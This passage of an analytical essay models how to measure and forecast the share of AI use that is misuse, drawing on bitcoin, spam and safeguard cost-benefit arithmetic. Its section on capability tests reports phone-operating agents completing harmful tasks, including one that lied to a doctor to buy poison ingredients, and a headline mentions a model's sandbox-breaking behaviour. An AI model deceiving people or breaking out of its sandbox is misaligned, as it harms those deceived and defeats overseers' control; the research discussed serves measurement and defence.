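For cryptocurrency, both misuse and total use can be measured in dollars. TRM's count for 2025 implies attributed volume of about $13 trillion, so the $11.4 billion in losses reported to the FBI is about 0.09% of it. TRM's own misuse share of 1.2% is much higher, as expected, because it covers the whole world and many other crimes.

If victims report only 14% of these losses, the real total is about $81 billion, more than the roughly $65 billion that TRM counted worldwide for all crime outside sanctions. Either victims of large cryptocurrency frauds report much more often than other victims, or the blockchain count misses a lot of fraud, or many of the losses in the FBI's total did not involve a cryptocurrency payment.

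For AI, the check works best when each victim requires at least one use of the tool, as with fake nudes of a particular person. Suppose a survey finds that 500,000 people in a country were targeted in a year, and image generators' records show 50,000 such images of people there. Then the images of at least 450,000 victims were either missed by the providers or made with tools outside their records. The real gap is larger because some victims never learn of the images.

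The gap could be smaller than it appears if some respondents answered incorrectly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a ten-country survey in which 2.2% of respondents said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. If 1% of people who had not been targeted answered yes by mistake, the true figure would be about 1.2%.

Fraud rarely allows this kind of check. One deepfake video can deceive thousands of people, so the number of victims doesn't set a minimum for the number of requests to an AI model. Mai (2026) points out in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* that incident reports rarely specify which models offenders used, so investigators usually can't assign cases to a provider. Losses are even harder to convert into a share of use. Dividing the FBI's $893 million by the number of chatbot conversations in a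 year would give dollars lost per conversation, which might help in judging harm but wouldn't show what share of the conversations were criminal.

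## Turning an early estimate into a forecast

An estimate of the misuse share covers a past period, but the rules and safeguards that people base on it will apply to later years. To forecast the share from that estimate, people also need to assume how fast misuse and legitimate use will each grow.

### The growth model

The odds of misuse are M / L, misuse divided by legitimate use instead of by all use. A share of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one misuse for every four legitimate uses. The two convert as follows:

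odds = s / (1 − s) and s = odds / (1 + odds)

If misuse grows at a steady rate g_M and legitimate use at a steady rate g_L, then after t years

ln(M / L) = ln(M₀ / L₀) + (g_M − g_L) × t

where M₀ and L₀ are the starting amounts. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, therefore changes in a straight line, at the growth rate of misuse minus that of legitimate use. These are continuous rates, so something that doubles every year has a rate of ln 2, or 0.69. If misuse grows by 50% a year while legitimate use doubles, the log-odds fall by 0.29 a year and the odds fall by a quarter.

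The share itself follows a curve, not a straight line. When the odds fall by 25%, a share of 50% drops by seven percentage points, to 43%, but a share of 1% drops by only 0.25 points.

### Projecting bitcoin's illegal share

Foley and colleagues give user counts for two dates about 16 months apart, which is just enough to fit the model.

| | Start of 2016 | April 2017 | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
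| Illegal users | 21 million | 27 million | +0.19 |
| Legal users | 21 million | 77 million | +0.97 |
| Log-odds | 0 | −1.05 | −0.79 |
| Illegal share | 50% | 26% | |

After one more year at the same rate, the log-odds would be −1.83 and the illegal share about 14%. A straight line through the two shares would instead give 8% in April 2018 and fall below zero about five months later.

However, these counts are close to running totals. Together they reach 104 million in April 2017, out of 106 million users in the whole sample. The 14% is therefore a projection for everyone who had ever used bitcoin, not for the people using it in April 2018.

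The distinction matters because a cumulative share lags behind current use. Between the two dates, the totals grew by 6 million illegal users and 56 million legal ones, so only about 10% of new users were illegal users. If people had kept joining at the same rate and in the same proportions, the cumulative share would have been 21% in April 2018 and could never have fallen below 10%. The log-odds model gives 14% because it assumes that growth compounds, which would have required 127 million new legal users in a single year. Foley and colleagues also plot monthly transactions, which suit the model better because they don't include people who have stopped using bitcoin.

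The 14% projection can't be checked directly against the later series from Chainalysis and from Makarov and Schoar, because they don't count users. In 2017, Chainalysis put darknet markets at under 1% of bitcoin transactions, while Foley and colleagues classed 26% of users as illegal. The projection would look far too high beside a figure like Chainalysis's, but most of the gap existed before the projection began.

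To test the forecast fairly, someone would have to rerun both of Foley and colleagues' methods on the ledger up to April 2018, with an updated list of darknet markets. The rerun would probably change the April 2017 figure too, because more data lets the clustering rule merge more addresses. The tester should therefore compare the projected change in log-odds with the change between the rerun's own estimates for April 2017 and April 2018.

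Rates of change are also easier to compare between series than levels are. Makarov and Schoar's revised series fell from about 4% of volume to under 0.4%, a drop in log-odds of at least 0.36 a year. That is less than half the rate in the user counts, but over a much longer period.

### From a first estimate to a range

A forecast of this kind takes four steps:

1. Fix the unit, the definition and the period, for example "the share of conversations on one company's chatbot in the first half of 2028 in which the user wants help with fraud". The definition should not depend on laws or company rules that may change.
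2. Correct the current estimate. Remove false positives, then divide by coverage. If the figure is new and investigators are still finding cases for that period, either multiply it by a revision ratio or use a lower coverage, but not both.
3. Choose a low and a high rate of change for the log-odds, based on comparable technologies.
4. Project every combination of the low and high inputs, and publish the range together with the inputs.

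The histories of bitcoin and email give some rates for the third step:

| Share | Period | Change | Log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin users who were illegal (cumulative) | 2016 to April 2017 | 50% to 26% | −0.8 |
| Bitcoin volume going to known illegal services | 2015 to mid-2021 | 4% to under 0.4% | −0.4 |
| Email that was spam | 2001 to 2003 | 7% to over 50% | +1.3 |
| Email that was spam | 2003 to 2010 | 50% to 90% | +0.3 |
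| Email that was spam | 2010 to 2024 | 90% to 47% | −0.2 |

The spam figures come from different organisations, so these rates are rough. The fastest changes lasted only a year or two, and over longer periods the rates were closer to zero.

A hypothetical chatbot provider finds misuse in 0.1% of conversations. Its tests suggest that it detects between 25% and 75% of misuse, so the true share is between 0.13% and 0.4%. It expects the log-odds of misuse to change by between −0.5 and +0.5 a year, which would multiply the odds by between 0.37 and 2.7 over two years.

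| Misuse share after two years | Log-odds −0.5 a year | No change | Log-odds +0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage 75% (0.13% now) | 0.05% | 0.13% | 0.36% |
| Coverage 25% (0.4% now) | 0.15% | 0.40% | 1.1% |

The forecast ranges from 0.05% to 1.1%, a factor of 22. Uncertainty about coverage contributes a factor of 3, and uncertainty about growth contributes a factor of 7.4. The growth factor increases with the length of the forecast, and with these inputs it matches the coverage factor at about 13 months. A provider forecasting six months ahead would therefore learn more from measuring its coverage, while one forecasting five years ahead would learn more from studying growth rates.

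Combining the most extreme inputs gives a cautious range. If each input range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent and roughly normal on a log scale, a 90% range for the result is narrower, about 0.07% to 0.7%. But the errors may well not be independent, because a new kind of misuse can be both hard to detect and fast-growing, the combination that produces the 1.1%.

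Growth rates of ±0.5 would have failed in two of the cases above. Someone using them in 2001 would have forecast that spam would make up at most 17% of email in 2003, but it made up over half. Someone using them at the start of 2016 would have forecast that 34% or more of bitcoin users would be illegal users in April 2017, but 26% were. Rates of −0.8 to +1.3, which cover all the history in the table, would widen the AI forecast to between 0.03% and 5%. The wider range is easier to defend for a new technology that people can use to automate misuse.

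The provider must also say whether it is forecasting the true share of misuse or its own published figure. Readers can score a forecast of the published figure when the next edition comes out, but that figure will depend partly on how good detection is by then. Scoring a forecast of the true share requires a new estimate of coverage.

### Adoption, prices and agents

Legitimate use of AI has grown faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Most forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they reached $100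 billion by July.

If a forecaster had predicted misuse correctly but used the 4% figure for legitimate use, the actual odds of misuse would have been 30% lower than forecast. If they had also underestimated misuse by the same proportion, the two errors would have cancelled out. A forecaster who underestimates overall adoption can therefore still get the share of misuse right, as long as lawful users and offenders take up the technology at similar rates.

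Todd gives two reasons for his early errors, and both apply here. He placed his forecasts about halfway between the recent, faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, which is close to how log-odds treat the same changes. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and the other two were much too low. The sample is small, but it is another reason to make ranges wide. His median forecast for revenue in 2026, $225 billion, may instead turn out too high.

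Existing users can also start using a technology more often. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. When existing users start using a chatbot every day, they add many conversations, so the misuse share of conversations can fall while the misuse share of users stays the same.

Prices affect both misuse and legitimate use, so the effect of a price cut on the misuse share depends on which responds more. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Suppose that each 1% cut in price raises misuse by about 0.7% and legitimate use by about 0.5%. The log-odds of misuse then rise by the difference, 0.2, times ln 13, or about 0.5 a year, which would be enough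 to produce the entire high scenario in the example.

Lower prices could increase misuse more than lawful use, or less. Bulk scams earn very little per attempt, so lower costs could make many more of them profitable, as happened with spam. But a ransomware gang hoping for a million dollars hardly cares what the model costs, and lawful businesses that process millions of documents are sensitive to price, as bulk scammers are. The 13-fold figure also overstates the effect on tasks that models could do years ago, because Roodman and Bye find that the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year once a level of performance is two years old. By then, AI may be a small part of a scammer's expenses.

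AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, weaken the link between the number of offenders and the amount of misuse. Stewart describes an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or almost 2 billion on cheaper ones. The 170 million agents would work as many hours as about 720 million full-time employees. If offenders controlled 0.1% of that capacity, they would have the equivalent of 720,000 full-time workers. It is unclear whether there will be demand for so many agents, and lawful users will run most of them, so the misuse share could rise or fall.

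Offenders seem to be handing more of the work to AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that collects published reports of cyberattacks involving AI, lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI ran at least part of the attack by itself in 13 of the 2025 cases (16%) and 79 of the 2026 cases (45%). Like other incident databases, the site is limited by counting only published reports, so misuse could be growing much faster or more slowly than the totals. On an annual basis, the totals rose about 2.5-fold, a rate of 0.92. If misuse grew at that rate and legitimate use doubled over the same year, the log-odds of misuse rose by 0.23.

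### Evidence from tests of what AI can do

Many studies test whether AI systems will carry out harmful tasks. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. Agents built on five models attempted 50 harmful tasks on real phones, including fraud, harassment and buying ingredients for explosives, and completed 68.8% of them on average. One small model that anyone can download completed 39 of the 50, averaging 58 seconds per task, compared with 78 seconds for a person.

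At those speeds, one phone running day and night could attempt about 1,500 tasks a day, compared with about 370 for a person working eight hours. The tests are therefore good evidence that a few offenders could produce a lot of misuse, but not of how many offenders do, because the researchers wrote or selected every request. A completion rate of 68.8% means about 69 completed offences if offenders make 100 attempts and 68,800 if they make 100,000. The number of attempts depends on how many people want to commit the offence, how many of them choose to use AI and how often they try.

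Tests can be more informative about the frequency of misuse when systems fail them than when they pass. If no available model can complete a task, successful misuse of that kind must be close to zero, however many people attempt it. That evidence can go out of date quickly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030, but tests then showed that it already had.

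Offenders may also ignore a capability that works if another method is simpler. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a workshop in which experts planned how a malicious person might misuse an AI system designed to monitor for disease outbreaks. They found that using the system to design a harmful pathogen made the plan slower and more complicated than the alternatives. The system seemed more useful for causing false alarms to distract from a real attack.

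In cybersecurity, we can already make an early comparison between AI's capability and the harm it causes. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious software flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos model. Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compared polls from June and September and found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

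This is some evidence that a jump in capability doesn't bring an equal jump in harm, at least within a few months. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. But polls of individuals miss attacks on companies, and they can't detect small changes. With 1,000 respondents in each of two polls, a rise from 10% to 12% reporting an incident would be within the margin of error.

### Forecasts and surveys of experts

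The available expert forecasts mostly concern disasters. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Over three rounds, participants could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. They estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was above 10%, even assuming that governments and companies took practical precautions. Saeri and colleagues caution that the numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

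Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites much lower estimates from other experts, who thought a catastrophe involving AI had a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. Differences in who answered and in what counted as a catastrophe may explain some of the gap, but estimates this far apart give a forecaster little to rely on. The institute has launched a dashboard on which several AI models forecast biological, cyber and other risks every week. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models also estimate how each risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might happen.

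These forecasts concern how likely severe events are or how they might happen, not the share of AI use that will be misuse. One likely reason is that forecasters have no agreed baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes criminal uses of AI-generated content as well documented but finds little systematic data on how common they are. If a provider published a misuse share twice a year, using a fixed definition, forecasting sites could ask users to predict the next figure. Scoring those predictions would gradually show which growth rates to trust.

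### Share and severity

One objection to forecasting the misuse share is that a tiny share can include the worst harm. Suppose a service has 10 billion conversations a year. Ten million of them, or 0.1%, help with petty fraud that costs victims an average of $10 per conversation, or $100 million in total. Another ten conversations each add a one in a thousand chance of an attack that would cost $100 billion. Those ten are only a billionth of all use, but their expected cost is $1 billion, ten times the cost of the fraud.

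The share can also fall while harm increases. If total use grows fivefold and the misuse share halves, the amount of misuse is 2.5 times what it was. Someone planning police budgets or support for victims therefore needs a forecast of the amount of misuse, M, rather than the share, s.

Both points are right, but the share is still necessary for deciding whether to monitor or restrict everyone's use. Let b be the harm that a safeguard prevents when it blocks one misuse, and c the cost of wrongly blocking one legitimate use. A safeguard with sensitivity a and false-positive rate f is worth having if

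b / c > (f / a) × (L / M)

The last term is the inverse of the odds of misuse, which is about 2,000 at the low end of the earlier forecast and 90 at the high end. If misuse is 0.05% of use, a safeguard with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% is worth having only if preventing one misuse is worth at least 22 times as much as avoiding one wrongful block. If the share is 1.1%, preventing one misuse has to be worth only about the same as avoiding one wrongful block. If the provider thinks preventing one misuse is worth 10 times as much, the safeguard is worth having at the high end of the forecast but not at the low end.

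A more precise safeguard makes the decision depend less on the misuse share. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests, with safeguards that the company considers equally strong. If a provider cut its false-positive rate by that much without catching less misuse, the required ratio at the low end would fall from 22 to 10.

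For the worst harms, the inequality can hold at almost any share of misuse. In the example with ten dangerous conversations, L / M is a billion, so the required ratio is about 11 million. If a wrongful block cost $1, the same safeguard would still be justified, because blocking one of those conversations prevents an expected $100 million of harm. The calculation then depends mostly on the probability and size of the attack, which can't be determined by counting past misuse.

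### Coding, images and biology

The misuse share for a whole service averages very different activities, such as Grok's image requests and its far more numerous text conversations. An invented service shows what this does to a forecast:

| Kind of use | Fraction of all use | Misuse share |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | 0.05% |
| Images | 10% | 1% |
| Biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Everything else | 49% | 0.1% |
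| All use | 100% | 0.17% |

If coding grows to 45% of use and images shrink to 5%, the overall share of misuse falls to 0.12%, even though no kind of use has become safer. If misuse of biology instead rises tenfold, the overall share goes from 0.169% to 0.170%, a change too small to notice. A forecaster should therefore project each kind of use separately and add up the results only if someone needs a total.

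The growth model suits some kinds of AI use better than others. For coding, a provider has a large, continuous record of use, but agents add so many calls and tokens that the provider should count tasks or users instead. Misuse of image tools can jump when a company changes a product. Grok's output of images rose fourteenfold in nine days, an increase that would take more than five years at a steady growth rate of 0.5 a year. A forecast for images should include a separate scenario for such a jump, with its own probability.

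Serious misuse of biology is probably too rare for anyone to estimate a growth rate, and much of it would look like ordinary research. Forecasting the number of attacks makes more sense. If a forecaster expects an average of 0.02 attacks a year and assumes they are independent, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%.
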